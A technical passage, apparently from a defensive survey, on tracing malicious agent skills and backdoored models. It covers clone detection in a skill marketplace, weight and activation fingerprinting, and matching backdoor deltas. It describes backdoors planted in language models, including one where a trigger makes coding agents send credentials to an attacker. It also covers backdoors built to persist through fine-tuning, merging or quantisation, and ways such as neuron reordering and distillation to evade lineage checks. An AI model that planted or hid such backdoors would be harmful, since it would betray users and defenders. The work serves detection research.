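The choice of method hardly matters for copies with light edits. MinHash and whole-file TF-IDF found every copy with only cosmetic changes and at least 94% of those with partial edits. The methods differ almost entirely on rewritten clones, which account for all 11 that SkillReuse missed. MinHash does badly on these because a rewritten skill shares few exact runs of characters with the original.

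These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose each method's threshold using the same 300 pairs. When they tested SkillReuse on pairs left out of its training, its F1 averaged 0.920. They also built a larger, harder set of 450 pairs, on which its F1 fell to 0.886, its precision to 88.8% and its recall on rewritten clones to 74.5%. The best of the other methods reached an F1 of 0.850.

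Even the larger set may be too easy, because the hard negatives were limited to pairs with a similarity between 0.15 and 0.45. This excludes pairs of unrelated skills that look more alike, which are the most likely to cause false matches.

### How links turn into one enormous cluster

Zhu and colleagues then ran SkillReuse on 137,470 skills from a public marketplace. They raised the threshold to 0.80, which gave 98.3% precision on the 300 pairs. The tool linked 1.06 million pairs, and 66.8% of the skills had at least one link. Exact hashing identified only 14.6% of the skills as duplicates.

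It is hard to know how many of the links are wrong. Clones made up half of the test pairs but are only a tiny fraction of the pairs in a marketplace. SkillReuse discarded pairs with very different prose and scored the remaining 5 billion. A false positive rate of one in 10,000 would produce 500,000 false links, nearly half of the total. The real rate may be much lower, since most of the 5 billion pairs are easier to tell apart than hard negatives, but a test with 150 unrelated pairs can't measure a rate that small.

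False links do more damage when a tool groups skills into clusters. Zhu and colleagues put two skills in the same cluster if any chain of links connects them. The largest cluster contained 61,651 skills, or 45% of the collection. The other 30,141 linked skills formed 10,364 clusters, averaging about three skills each.

A cluster can contain skills that have no lines in common, so the 61,651 skills in this one may not share an origin. Suppose the first skill in a chain consists of lines 1–100, the second of lines 6–105, and each later skill starts and ends five lines further on. Each skill shares 95 of 105 distinct lines with the next, so their Jaccard similarity is 0.90, high enough to link them at any sensible threshold. The twenty-first skill consists of lines 101–200 and shares none of them with the first. All 21 end up in one cluster, even though every link between neighbours is correct.

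False links make this worse, because a single one can merge two clusters. Even if the 98.3% precision held for the whole marketplace, about 18,000 of the 1.06 million links would be false, and there are only 10,365 clusters with more than one skill.

A defender who blocked a whole cluster because of one malicious member could block nearly half of the marketplace. Looking only at skills directly linked to the malicious one is much safer. A defender who needs clusters can require every member to be similar to every other member, or to one chosen representative. Either rule would split the chain of 21 skills into several groups, but it would also separate some real descendants from their ancestors if many small edits had changed them a great deal.

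### From a suspicious skill to its relatives

Zhu and colleagues used direct links when testing SkillReuse as a security tool. They began with 938 "seed" skills that matched text patterns for six kinds of security-relevant code, including reverse shells, database attacks and passwords written into the code. A seed is not necessarily malicious. Some teach penetration testing, where people attack a system with its owner's permission, and may have good reason to include a reverse shell.

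The 938 seeds had 16,587 links to 6,376 skills by 2,301 authors. In 2,676 of the links, or 16%, the linked skill contained the same kind of code as the seed. (The paper's introduction describes the 2,676 as skills, but its results section counts them as links.) The 16% is much higher than the share of skills in the whole marketplace that matched any of the patterns, which was 0.7%. A link to a seed is therefore a reasonable way to decide which skills to inspect first.

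However, the links probably found nothing the patterns had missed. Zhu and colleagues say they searched all 137,470 skills for the patterns, so a linked skill that contains one should already be among the 938. The links would be more useful for finding variants whose harmful code no longer fits the pattern, but this test could not show whether they find such variants, because it used the same patterns to judge the linked skills.

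A smaller test used skills known to be malicious. Zhu and colleagues decoded disguised installation commands to find 22 skills that ran ClawHavoc's Atomic Stealer payload, and confirmed each one against the campaign's known server address. SkillReuse linked these to other skills with scores of 0.94–0.96. Only three of the linked skills contained the payload. Most were harmless and shared only the ordinary instructions.

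The scores were high because the skills were alike. The attacker had apparently taken legitimate skills and added a short command, so the skills most similar to each malicious one were other versions of the legitimate skill. Raising the threshold would not remove these false matches, but it could exclude rewritten copies that do contain the payload. SkillReuse also reads only SKILL.md, so it would give the same score whether or not a separate script, like those that Antiy found, contained malicious code.

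The harmless relatives can still help a defender isolate the payload, just as an original chat template helps expose added lines. If a malicious skill has 300 lines and a harmless relative contains 295 of them, the defender can check the other five first. If those lines do the harm, the defender can search for them in every other skill, including ones with completely different instructions.

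## Comparing model weights to find shared ancestry

A fine-tuned copy of a malicious model may share no identical tensor or chunk with the original, but its weights are usually still very close. Two models trained from scratch have almost uncorrelated weights, even with the same architecture, because each starts from its own random numbers. This difference is large enough to test whether two models share ancestry, though a match can't show whether the related model is also malicious.

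### The cosine of two models' weights

The simplest method is to write out all of a model's weights as one long list and compute the cosine similarity between two such lists. Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *HuRef*, compared LLaMA-7B, an early language model from Meta, with ten of its descendants and with four models that have the same architecture but separate training. Here are six of the results:

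| Model | Relation to LLaMA-7B | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | fine-tuned | 0.9998 |
| Vicuna | fine-tuned | 0.9987 |
| Chinese-Alpaca | trained further on Chinese text, then fine-tuned | 0.9958 |
| Llama 2 | trained separately | 0.0151 |
| OpenLLaMA | trained separately | 0.0116 |
| Baichuan | trained separately | 0.0095 |

Chinese-Alpaca scored lowest among the descendants and Llama 2 scored highest among the separately trained models, so almost any threshold would separate the two groups.

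The scores of descendants are high because the cosine barely registers small changes. The difference between a derived model's weights and its base model's weights is the *weight delta*, also called a task vector. If the delta is perpendicular to the base model's weights and r times as long, then

cos = 1 / √(1 + r²)

An r of 0.02 gives 0.9998, which is Alpaca's score. Even an r of 0.1 gives 0.995.

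Very long training does lower the cosine. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, compared Llama 2 7B with models that had received different amounts of further training. (A *token* here is a word or part of a word.)

| Model | Further training | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.5 | 370 million tokens | 0.999 |
| Chinese-Llama-2 | 13 billion tokens | 0.928 |
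| CodeLlama | 500 billion tokens | 0.533 |
| Llemma | 700 billion tokens | 0.508 |

Even 0.508 is far above the paper's average of 0.034 for unrelated models. But it only just passes the paper's threshold of 0.5, which looks too high for this measure.

These results also weaken Zeng and colleagues' claim that a model can hardly move away from its base without losing its abilities. They had fine-tuned LLaMA-7B while deliberately lowering the cosine. At 0.97 the model averaged 40% on eight benchmarks, compared with 63% for ordinary Alpaca, and at 0.87 it averaged 33%, close to guessing. But CodeLlama and Llemma work well at about 0.5, so the lower scores probably came from forcing the cosine down, not from the distance itself.

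The cosine also depends on position, because it pairs each weight with the one in the same place in the other model. *Pruning*, which shrinks a model by removing neurons or whole layers, breaks this pairing. Tang and colleagues found that pruned versions of Llama 2 7B had a cosine of 0.02–0.03 with the original, no higher than an unrelated model's.

Reordering the neurons in a layer also lowers the cosine similarity between a model's weights and the original's. The order is arbitrary, so the model gives the same outputs as long as each neuron keeps its connections. In Tang and colleagues' test, the cosine similarity between the original and a reordered copy was 0.09 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.04 for Llama 3.1 8B.

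### Bit distance

Wang and colleagues, who wanted to identify a model's base so that they could compress the model against it, compare the weights bit by bit. Their *bit distance* is the average number of bits that differ between corresponding weights:

D = (1/n) Σ H(wᵢ, vᵢ)

Here n is the number of weights, and H is the Hamming distance between the binary forms of the i-th weight in each model. A bfloat16 weight has 16 bits, so D can range from 0 to 16.

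The number of flipped bits is only a rough guide to how much a weight has changed. Changing a weight from 0.02 to 0.0201 flips one bit, but so does changing it from 0.02 to −0.02. Changing it from 0.01556 to 0.01563 flips eight, much as going from 999 to 1,000 changes every digit. This matters less over billions of weights. Between models in the same family, most of the differences are in the least significant bits, and the sign bit almost never flips. Between unrelated models, the differences are spread fairly evenly over nearly all the bits.

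Wang and colleagues computed the distances between 311 models from four families: Llama 3, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They used a threshold of 4 bits to decide whether two models belonged to the same family, which gave an accuracy of 93.5%. Models from different families were usually more than 6 bits apart, and fine-tuned models stayed within about 6 bits of their base in simulations. They lowered the threshold from 6 to 4 because Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 are only about 4 bits apart, and a threshold of 6 would have put them in one family.

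A threshold of 4 misses any fine-tuned model between 4 and 6 bits from its base. It may also be the wrong correction for a defender tracing lineage. Separate training doesn't normally produce models 4 bits apart, so the short distance suggests that Meta built Llama 3.1 from Llama 3's weights. If so, the match was correct and the two models were wrongly labeled as separate families.

Bit distance requires two models with the same tensor shapes and number format, so it cannot handle pruned models or directly compare a quantised copy with its original. Like cosine similarity, it fails when somebody reorders the neurons.

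### Measures that ignore the order of neurons

Reordering can be a side effect of converting a model's file format rather than an attempt to hide something. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) points out that the standard tool for converting models to GGUF rearranges rows in some tensors of Llama-type models. A comparison must either undo this or use a measure that does not depend on row order.

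In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) compare models by the standard deviation of their attention weights, which measures how widely the weights are spread. Each layer of a language model has four attention matrices, called query, key, value and output, which control how the model combines information from different words. Computing the standard deviation of each matrix gives four curves per model, each with one point per layer. The researchers rescale each curve to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then compute the correlation between the corresponding curves of two models. If one model has fewer layers, they stretch its curves to fit.

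The curves looked almost identical before and after fine-tuning in the models tested. They also stayed similar when Alibaba turned a small Qwen model into a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network processes each token.

Even unrelated models can have similar curves. Among twelve models, most correlations were between 0.3 and 0.7, and some pairs within the Qwen family reached 0.9. Yoon and colleagues concluded from an average correlation of 0.927 that Huawei had built its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, which Huawei denied. The score is suspiciously high, but only slightly above the 0.9 reached within the Qwen family. Twelve models are also too few to show how often models with similar designs and training recipes could score that high without shared ancestry.

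Singular values are a second option. A matrix stretches space by different amounts in different directions, and its singular values are the amounts. Take these two matrices, where the second has the rows of the first in reverse order:

| Matrix | Flattened | Singular values |
|---|---|---|
| rows (3, 0) and (0, 2) | (3, 0, 0, 2) | 3 and 2 |
| rows (0, 2) and (3, 0) | (0, 2, 3, 0) | 3 and 2 |

The cosine between the flattened matrices is 0, but their singular values are identical. A small change to a matrix changes its singular values only slightly, so light fine-tuning should also leave them nearly the same. *Ghost in the Transformer* (2025) multiplies pairs of attention matrices and takes the singular values of the products. This makes the method resistant to rescaling as well, because two changes that compensate for each other in the model also cancel in the product. However, singular values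 discard a lot of information, so two quite different matrices can have the same ones.

Zeng and colleagues also use products in which the effects of reordering cancel, but they keep the whole product and compute cosines. They can then turn the result into a picture of a dog, with related models getting similar pictures. In Tang and colleagues' tests, this method scored 1.0000 after every reordering. It tolerated long training much less well than the plain cosine, scoring 0.46 for Chinese-Llama-2 and 0.02 for CodeLlama. A quantised copy of OLMo-2-7B scored 0.007 against its original.

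Zeng et al. (2026), in *AWM*, work out which neurons in two models correspond before comparing the models' weights. They report no errors on 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs, and a comparison takes under 30 seconds on a consumer graphics card.

The table shows which changes each basic measure still works after. "Probably" marks answers inferred from how the measure works rather than from a published test.

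| Change | Weight cosine | Bit distance | Deviation curves | Singular values of products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light fine-tuning | yes | usually | yes | yes |
| Quantisation | yes, after conversion back | no | probably | probably |
| Merging with a relative | yes | probably | probably | probably |
| Pruning | no | no | unclear | unclear |
| Reordering neurons | no | no | yes | yes |

Tang and colleagues tested merging on EvoLLM-JP-7B, a merge of three models, and found that it had a cosine similarity of at least 0.998 with each of them.

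### Sampling the weights

To compare complete sets of weights, a defender would have to store about 28 GB at full precision for Llama 2 7B alone. A *weight fingerprint*, a compact set of numbers computed from the weights, is much more practical.

Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, modelDNA, computes a fingerprint of about 1.5 MB without downloading the whole model. It reads the header of a safetensors or GGUF file, then requests only certain parts of the rest. For a model with 7 billion weights, it reads 100–300 MB instead of about 15 GB and takes around two minutes.

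The tool uses only a tensor's role, layer and size to choose which weights to read. It reads 32 blocks of 16,384 weights each, in positions that look random but are the same for every model of that shape. Two fingerprints therefore contain weights from the same positions, and the cosine between the samples is an estimate of the cosine between the complete tensors.

The sample is large enough for this purpose. It has 32 × 16,384 = 524,288 weights, and for unrelated weights the standard error of the cosine is approximately

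1 / √524,288 ≈ 0.0014

In one test, Bin Adil and Aamir took a 4-bit copy of Mistral 7B and converted a sample of its weights back to ordinary numbers. They read 149 MB of the 4.4 GB file and got a cosine similarity of 0.998 with the original model and 0.003 with an unrelated model of the same shape. The first score is more than 700 standard errors from zero, and the second is about two. Neighbouring weights may not be fully independent, which would make the true error larger, but even if it were ten times as large, the first score would still be more than 70 standard errors from zero.

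modelDNA combines the cosine with deviation curves, singular values and a comparison of the small tensors that keep a layer's values in a stable range. A logistic formula turns the four into a probability. If the tool can't compute one of them, it fills in the average for unrelated models, so the missing measure doesn't count as evidence of a relationship. It reports a match at a probability of 0.90 or more. Between 0.50 and 0.90 it abstains, calling the evidence suggestive but not conclusive.

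Bin Adil and Aamir tested it on models whose developers had documented their origins:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Related pairs reported as matches | 13 of 13 |
| Correct parent ranked first among 8 candidates | 13 of 13 |
| Unrelated pairs reported as matches | 0 of 107 |
| Lowest probability for a related pair | 0.943 |
| Highest probability for an unrelated pair | 0.660 |

The paper reports that no pair fell in the abstention band, but the highest probability for an unrelated pair is inside that band. With a threshold of 0.5, that pair would have been a false match. The test is also small, and zero errors in 107 pairs is compatible with a true error rate of a few percent.

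Bin Adil and Aamir left two more models out of the scores because they expected modelDNA to abstain on them. One was SOLAR-10.7B, whose developers had expanded a 32-layer model to 48 layers. modelDNA returned "no match" for it, which a defender would consider a missed variant. The other was a quantised copy in a packed format called GPTQ. modelDNA could not unpack it but still ranked the right parent first.

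modelDNA can also misidentify how two models are related. It labelled a lightly fine-tuned Llama 2 model as a quantised copy because the cosine was 0.9998. At 4 bits, the rounding errors from quantisation are about as large as the changes from light fine-tuning, so the cosine doesn't distinguish between them. modelDNA also doesn't read PyTorch's .bin files.

### Working out what went into a merge

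Many public models are merges, which combine the weights of several fine-tuned models. If one of those models is known to be malicious, a defender will want to know how much it contributed to the merge.

Since modelDNA samples the same positions in every model, the sample from a merge is roughly the same weighted average of its parents' samples. In principle, the tool only has to find the proportions that fit best. The difficulty is that the parents usually share a base and are almost identical, so many different proportions fit nearly as well. Subtracting the base model first solves this. Here is an example with two weights per model:

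| Model | Weights | Weight delta |
|---|---|---|
| Base | (100, 100) | (0, 0) |
| Parent A | (101, 100) | (1, 0) |
| Parent B | (100, 102) | (0, 2) |
| Merge | (100.6, 100.8) | (0.6, 0.8) |

The two parents' weights are almost parallel, but their deltas are perpendicular. The merge's delta is 0.6 times A's plus 0.4 times B's, so the merge is 60% A and 40% B.

Bin Adil and Aamir tested modelDNA on merges with published recipes. The published proportions for Monarch-7B's three parents are 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and modelDNA recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. For another merge, whose proportions vary from layer to layer, the recovered values correlated with the published ones at 0.999 in the attention tensors and 0.970 in the other tensors.

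Despite the accurate proportions, modelDNA did not certify Monarch-7B as a merge. Adding a second parent always improves the fit a little by chance, even an unrelated one, so the tool requires a substantial improvement over the best single parent. Monarch-7B's improvement was too small, partly because two of its parents have very similar deltas and partly because the merging method randomly drops some of the changes.

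The tool also needs a list of possible parents. When Bin Adil and Aamir left the true parent of one model off the list, the best fit gave a grandparent a share of 0.44. A defender who had only the grandparent on record could easily mistake it for a parent.

### Cisco's Model Provenance Kit

The technology company Cisco offers a similar open-source tool, the Model Provenance Kit, with fingerprints of about 150 base models. It works in two stages. The first compares the models' configurations, such as the number and size of layers, before loading any weights. If this doesn't settle the matter, the second stage computes five signals from the weights:

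- how the embeddings of different tokens relate to one another
- how the lengths of the embeddings are distributed
- the values in the normalisation layers, the same kind of small tensors that modelDNA compares
- how the overall size of the weights varies from layer to layer
- the cosine between samples of corresponding weights

The kit also compares tokenizers but leaves them out of the score, because separately trained models can share one, as StableLM and Pythia do.

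Cisco tested the kit on 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs and reported four errors. All four involved drastic changes, such as reducing a 12-layer model to 4 layers of half the width or replacing the whole vocabulary. The errors appear to be related pairs that the kit missed, which would make the miss rate 4 in 55, or about 7%.

Cisco's claim about the first stage, that two models with identical architecture specifications "can be confidently classified as related", is harder to accept. Baichuan, OpenLLaMA and InternLM all have the architecture of LLaMA-7B, but the cosine similarity between each model's weights and LLaMA-7B's is about 0.01. Cisco's announcement explains that a configuration file can't show whether somebody copied the weights or trained new ones. It also reports that the kit correctly classified OpenLLaMA and Llama 2 as unrelated, but doesn't explain why the first stage had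 not already matched them. Their configurations may differ in some detail that the kit checks.

*Models don't have passports*, a later study by Cisco and the company VAIL (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026), takes the more sensible position that a shared architecture does not establish lineage by itself, and that similar weights are evidence of lineage but not proof. The researchers ranked models using only the five weight signals. A defender should do the same, because anyone can train a harmless model with the same architecture as a malicious one.

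Chang and colleagues used the kit on Nemotron, a family of models from the chip company NVIDIA, some of which started from Qwen or Llama weights. For each Nemotron model, they found the 15 most similar models in a catalogue of 184 and counted how many were Qwen models:

| Origin of the Nemotron model's weights | Models | Qwen share of the 15 nearest |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 22 | 20.9% |
| NVIDIA | 9 | 11.9% |
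| Llama | 6 | 0.0% |

Qwen models made up 12.0% of the catalogue, so the averages do show the ancestry. The 20.9% figure probably understates it, because other Nemotron models built on Qwen can take some of the same 15 places but are counted as NVIDIA models.

### Comparing activations

When two models have different shapes, a defender can compare their *activations*, the intermediate numbers they compute while processing a text. *REEF* does this with a measure called centered kernel alignment. Both models process the same texts, typically 200. For each model, the tool makes a table of how similar the activations are for every pair of texts, then compares the two tables. If texts 3 and 17 produce similar activations in both models, and texts 3 and 40 produce different ones in both, the score rises. The score doesn't depend on the order or number of neurons.

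Scores on this measure stay high after long training. In Tang and colleagues' tests, CodeLlama and Llemma both scored at least 0.995, even though their weights had drifted far from Llama 2's. But unrelated models also scored highly. The next table shows results for seven model families, with a threshold of 0.5 throughout. TrFP is Tang and colleagues' own method.

| Method | Average, related pairs | Average, unrelated pairs | Related pairs matched | Unrelated pairs matched |
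|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight cosine | 0.906 | 0.034 | 91.7% | 0% |
| HuRef's products | 0.933 | 0.003 | 93.9% | 0% |
| REEF | 0.889 | 0.728 | 100% | 100% |
| TrFP | 0.887 | 0.248 | 100% | 0% |

REEF matched all 672 unrelated pairs, partly because it used thousands of activations per text but only 200 texts. At that ratio, any two texts look about equally different, so the tables of any two models look alike. Tang and colleagues generated two sets of random numbers in place of activations, with 8,192 numbers for each of 200 texts. The two sets had a similarity score of 0.976, which a standard correction reduced to 0.001.

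Even with the correction, REEF's scores for related and unrelated models overlap, with averages of 0.801 and 0.646. The small base model Qwen3-1.7B was closer to Qwen2.5-7B, which Tang and colleagues count as unrelated, than to its own fine-tuned version. Training seems to be the other reason unrelated models score high, apparently because models that learn from similar text come to represent it in similar ways. When Tang and colleagues replaced the weights of seven models with random ones, the average corrected score fell from 0.69 to 0.46.

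TrFP measures how much each layer changes the activations, instead of comparing the activations themselves. It separated all the related pairs from the unrelated ones in this test and also matched pruned models, with scores of at least 0.88. Its fingerprints are under 0.3 MB. These results come from its own developers. The gap between scores for related and unrelated models is narrower than with the weight cosine.

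Activations can also reveal whether a copy's safety training has been removed. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a fingerprint based on how a model internally represents requests that it refuses. Ordinary fine-tuned and quantised copies score above 0.9 against the original, and unrelated families score near zero. Copies without the safety training score about 0.5, so an intermediate score suggests a related model that no longer refuses harmful requests.

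### Comparing outputs

Sometimes a defender can only send questions to a model and read the answers, for example when it runs on somebody else's server. In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) test lineage with multiple-choice questions. The idea resembles catching students who copied from each other. Unusual wrong answers that two students share are more suspicious than shared right answers, since both students may have studied.

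Stemma starts with 3,000 questions and keeps 40 that the original model answers wrongly, confidently and consistently, even when the options are reordered. It also drops questions that an unrelated model tends to get wrong in the same way. The score is the share of the original's answers that the suspect model repeats. A fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B repeated 39 of the 40 answers. Qwen3-1.7B repeated 10, which is what guessing among four options would give.

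On 770 pairs of models, Stemma found 87.8% of the related pairs at a false positive rate of 1%. It found 93.5% in a second test that varied the models' instructions and settings. Building the fingerprint requires the original model's probabilities for each option, but checking a suspect model requires only its answers. Zhang and colleagues did not test Stemma against deliberate evasion. They expect that an attacker could weaken it by altering the model's answers to similar questions, because the questions come from a public collection.

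A more basic problem is that similar outputs may come from similar training data. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *TokenPrint*, gave models 250 unfinished statements, such as "The capital of France is", and recorded the 20 tokens that each model considered most likely to come next, as read from a layer near the end. They then computed the Jaccard similarity between the lists:

| Relationship | Pairs | Average similarity |
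|---|---|---|
| Same training data, no shared weights | 3 | 0.48 |
| Fine-tuned model and its base | 3 | 0.39 |
| No documented relationship | 418 | 0.22 |

The models with no shared weights were more alike than the actual parents and children. After a correction for shared vocabulary, the first two averages are almost equal, at 0.35 and 0.33. Each group had only three pairs, but other models trained on the same data, including some from another organisation, gave similar results. TokenPrint would therefore produce false matches if used to test lineage. It might still help a defender who suspects that two models learned from the same poisoned dataset.

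The measure is also better at narrowing down the candidates than at identifying the exact parent. For five fine-tuned models with known bases, the true base was always among the two most similar of 33 candidates, but it ranked first only once. Quantisation can also make a copy hard to distinguish from a fine-tuned version. The 4-bit copies scored 0.82–0.85 against their originals, while Qwen2.5-32B and its fine-tuned version scored 0.81 against each other.

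### Distillation

In *distillation*, a developer trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. The student can learn a great deal without receiving any of the teacher's weights, so every measure that compares weights will treat the two as unrelated. Better fingerprinting cannot change that, because the weights contain no link to find. Defenders who rely on these measures could therefore miss a student that has inherited a backdoor. Chang and colleagues cite research in which specially designed backdoors passed from teacher to student.

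The word "distilled" can be confusing, because many student models start from an existing model. The Chinese company DeepSeek made a well-known set of distilled models by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on the outputs of its own model, R1. Comparing weights will correctly trace these models to Qwen or Llama but will not show their link to R1. When a benchmark includes distilled models like these, a method may score highly only because it can recognise the student's base model.

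A student model's outputs may preserve some trace of its teacher. In Wu and colleagues' test, the closest match for DeepSeek's 14-billion-weight student was the 32-billion-weight student of the same teacher, which scored 0.47, while its own base, Qwen2.5-14B, scored 0.46. The difference is tiny and the two students' bases come from the same family, so this is only a hint that a shared teacher can be as easy to detect as a shared ancestor.

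## Matching a known backdoor in weights

A lineage test cannot distinguish variants of a backdoored model from harmless models built on the same base. To find the variants, a defender has to compare only the changes each developer made to that base.

An idealised numerical example shows the difference. A base model's weights, written as a single vector, have length 1. An attacker plants a backdoor by adding a delta of length 0.05. Somebody else fine-tunes the same base for a harmless purpose, which also adds a delta of length 0.05. A third person downloads the poisoned model and fine-tunes it further, adding a second delta of the same length. In this example, all the deltas are perpendicular to the base and to one another.

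| Compared with the poisoned model | Cosine of the weights | Cosine of the deltas |
|---|---|---|
| Its own descendant | 0.9988 | 0.71 |
| The harmless model | 0.9975 | 0 |

Both models correctly pass any sensible lineage threshold, because both are relatives of the poisoned model. Subtracting the base model's weights from each and comparing the resulting deltas separates them. The descendant's delta is the sum of the poisoned delta and an orthogonal delta of equal length, so its cosine similarity with the poisoned delta is 1/√2. The harmless model's delta has a cosine similarity of 0 with the poisoned delta.

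In this idealised case, the cosine falls slowly with later fine-tuning. If the weight change from that fine-tuning has k times the norm of the poisoned delta, the cosine is 1/√(1 + k²), which is 0.32 for k = 3 and 0.10 for k = 10.

### What the comparison needs

The defender first needs the known poisoned model's weights, or at least a sample of them, to compare against. If a knowledge base stores only file hashes, the defender cannot make this comparison after the hosting site deletes the model.

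The defender also needs to subtract the right base model. Suppose the attacker started from the official chat version of a model, but the defender subtracts the original pretrained version. The delta for every fine-tune of the chat version then also includes the difference between the chat and pretrained versions. If that shared difference is twice as long as the other deltas, the harmless model scores 0.80 and the descendant 0.91, so most of the separation between them is lost.

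Finally, a defender must align the weights by undoing any reordering of neurons before subtracting. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) point out in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that reordering a model's neurons makes the delta large in every direction, which hid backdoors from the weight-based methods they tested.

Quantisation is less of an obstacle. The 4-bit copy of Mistral 7B that Bin Adil and Aamir examined had a cosine of 0.998 with the original, which implies a rounding error about 6% as long as the weights. If the poisoned delta is 5% as long as the weights and the rounding error is perpendicular to it, a 4-bit copy of the poisoned model should score about 0.62. But if the known sample is also quantised, the two files may share some rounding errors, which would raise the score of a harmless model too.

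### Harmless deltas that look alike

Real deltas can be strongly correlated. Two of the three models merged into Monarch-7B have deltas that correlate at 0.987, although nobody has suggested that either is malicious. Bin Adil and Aamir say such correlations can come from training on overlapping data or fine-tuning from the same fine-tuned model. If one of these two models had contained a backdoor, a delta comparison would have shown the other as a near-perfect match.

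Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Vectors*, measured the overlap between deltas in CLIP, a family of models that relate images to text. Harmless models trained for the same image-recognition task had deltas with a cosine similarity of 0.54–0.56, so a threshold of 0.5 would have matched them all.

The reason is that a poisoned model's delta usually has two parts, one for the task the model openly performs and one for the backdoor. Suppose the task part is four times as long as the backdoor part, and the two are perpendicular. The table gives the idealised scores of two other models against the whole poisoned delta and against the backdoor part alone:

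| New model | Whole delta | Backdoor part alone |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, trained on the same task data | 0.97 | 0 |
| Different task, same backdoor | 0.06 | 0.24 |

Comparing whole deltas ranks the two models in the wrong order. To isolate the backdoor, Pawlak and colleagues subtract a clean model fine-tuned for the same task, rather than the base model, from the backdoored one. They call the result a *backdoor vector*.

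This works less well in practice than in the table, because two training runs for the same task don't produce the same delta. When two deltas have a cosine of 0.55, subtracting one from the other leaves a remainder about 95% as long as either. Backdoor vectors from a simple attack called BadNets had cosines of 0.39–0.47 with one another, lower than those between harmless deltas. Backdoor vectors from BadMerging, an attack designed to survive merging, had cosines of 0.60–0.72. All these figures come from vision models, and the deltas of language models may behave differently.

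A backdoor can also be too small for a whole-model comparison to detect. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) made Microsoft's Phi-2 produce a chosen word after a trigger by changing about 0.0002% of its weights, or roughly 5,600 out of 2.8 billion, in two tensors. Ordinary fine-tuning would add a much larger delta, so the cosine between the whole deltas would fall towards 0. The defender should then use a containment test, which compares only the positions that the attacker changed. The score should stay high if the attacker's changes at those positions are larger than those from fine-tuning.

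### Adapters

A LoRA adapter, the most common type, needs no subtraction because it is already a delta. For each weight matrix it modifies, the file stores two thin matrices, B and A, whose product BA is the change to the weights. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, an adapter of rank 16, meaning that B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, stores 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

Different factors can have the same product, so comparing the factors can give a badly wrong answer. Here is an example of rank 1:

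| Adapter | B (column) | A (row) | Product BA |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 2) | (3, 4) | rows (3, 4) and (6, 8) |
| Second | (−1, −2) | (−3, −4) | rows (3, 4) and (6, 8) |

The adapters do exactly the same thing. The cosine between their B factors is −1, as is the cosine between their A factors, and their tensor hashes differ. In general, for any invertible matrix M,

(BM)(M⁻¹A) = BA

so the defender must compare the products. This doesn't require computing them in full. The dot product of B₁A₁ and B₂A₂ equals the sum of the diagonal entries of (B₁ᵀB₂)(A₂A₁ᵀ), and at rank 16 each bracket is only a 16 × 16 table.

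The same calculation can match an adapter to a complete model. If somebody merges a malicious adapter into its base model and uploads the result, subtracting the base weights recovers approximately BA. Both adapters must have been made for the same base, and shared task data is still a problem.

### Whether the backdoor still works

A descendant can keep most of a poisoned delta after its backdoor has stopped working. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, planted a backdoor in three coding models. When a certain comment appeared in the code, the model issued a command that sent a file of credentials to an attacker. The researchers then trained the models as an unsuspecting developer would, first on 5,000 examples of harmless coding work and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful solutions. The table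 shows how often the trigger worked on 100 test prompts:

| Model size | Before | After training on examples | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Training on examples removed most of the backdoor, and reinforcement learning barely changed the rest. In a second test, with the trigger as early as possible in the conversation, the largest model's backdoor rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. With 100 prompts, that increase could be due to chance.

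Cui, Han and colleagues similarly found in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) that ordinary backdoors lost 50–70% of their effectiveness after several rounds of fine-tuning. Both teams also showed that attackers can make backdoors last much longer, with success rates of 74% on Zhan and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model and over 99% in Cui and colleagues' tests.

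Merging can weaken a backdoor even more. When Pawlak and colleagues merged one backdoored model with nine clean ones, the BadNets backdoor worked on under 0.3% of triggered images, but the BadMerging backdoor worked on 27% in one dataset and 84% in another. *BadJudge* (2025) attributes the weakening to dilution, which is stronger when the poisoned model makes up less of the merge.

The merged model's delta would still show the poisoned model's contribution. If a merge combines ten perpendicular deltas of equal length, each has a cosine of 0.32 with the result, whether or not the backdoor still works. The score becomes hard to interpret when the deltas are as similar as Pawlak and colleagues' harmless ones. If every pair has a cosine of 0.55, a model that went into the merge scores 0.77 and an equally similar model that did not scores 0.71.

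The evidence on quantisation is mixed:

- In *Quantization Blindspots* (2025), backdoors kept success rates above 90% at 8 and 4 bits. The five defences tested made two detections in ten experiments at full precision and none at 8 bits.
- *TrojanMaxxing* (2026) tested backdoors that AI agents had written directly into the weights of models that process images and text. One backdoored content-moderation model kept a success rate of 100% at both precisions. In the other moderation models, quantisation removed the backdoor but also ruined the model.
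- *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) studied backdoors that quantisation itself activates. Whether one survived a change of quantisation method depended on the model, with transfer scores of 0.55 for one translation model and 0.06 for another.

A backdoor can be absent from the uploaded file and appear only after merging or 8-bit quantisation, according to *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026).

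A defender who finds a matching delta should therefore run the model with the known trigger, which the knowledge base ought to record. A few prompts are not enough. If the backdoor works 7% of the time, 10 triggered prompts will miss it about 48% of the time, and 50 will miss it about 3% of the time.

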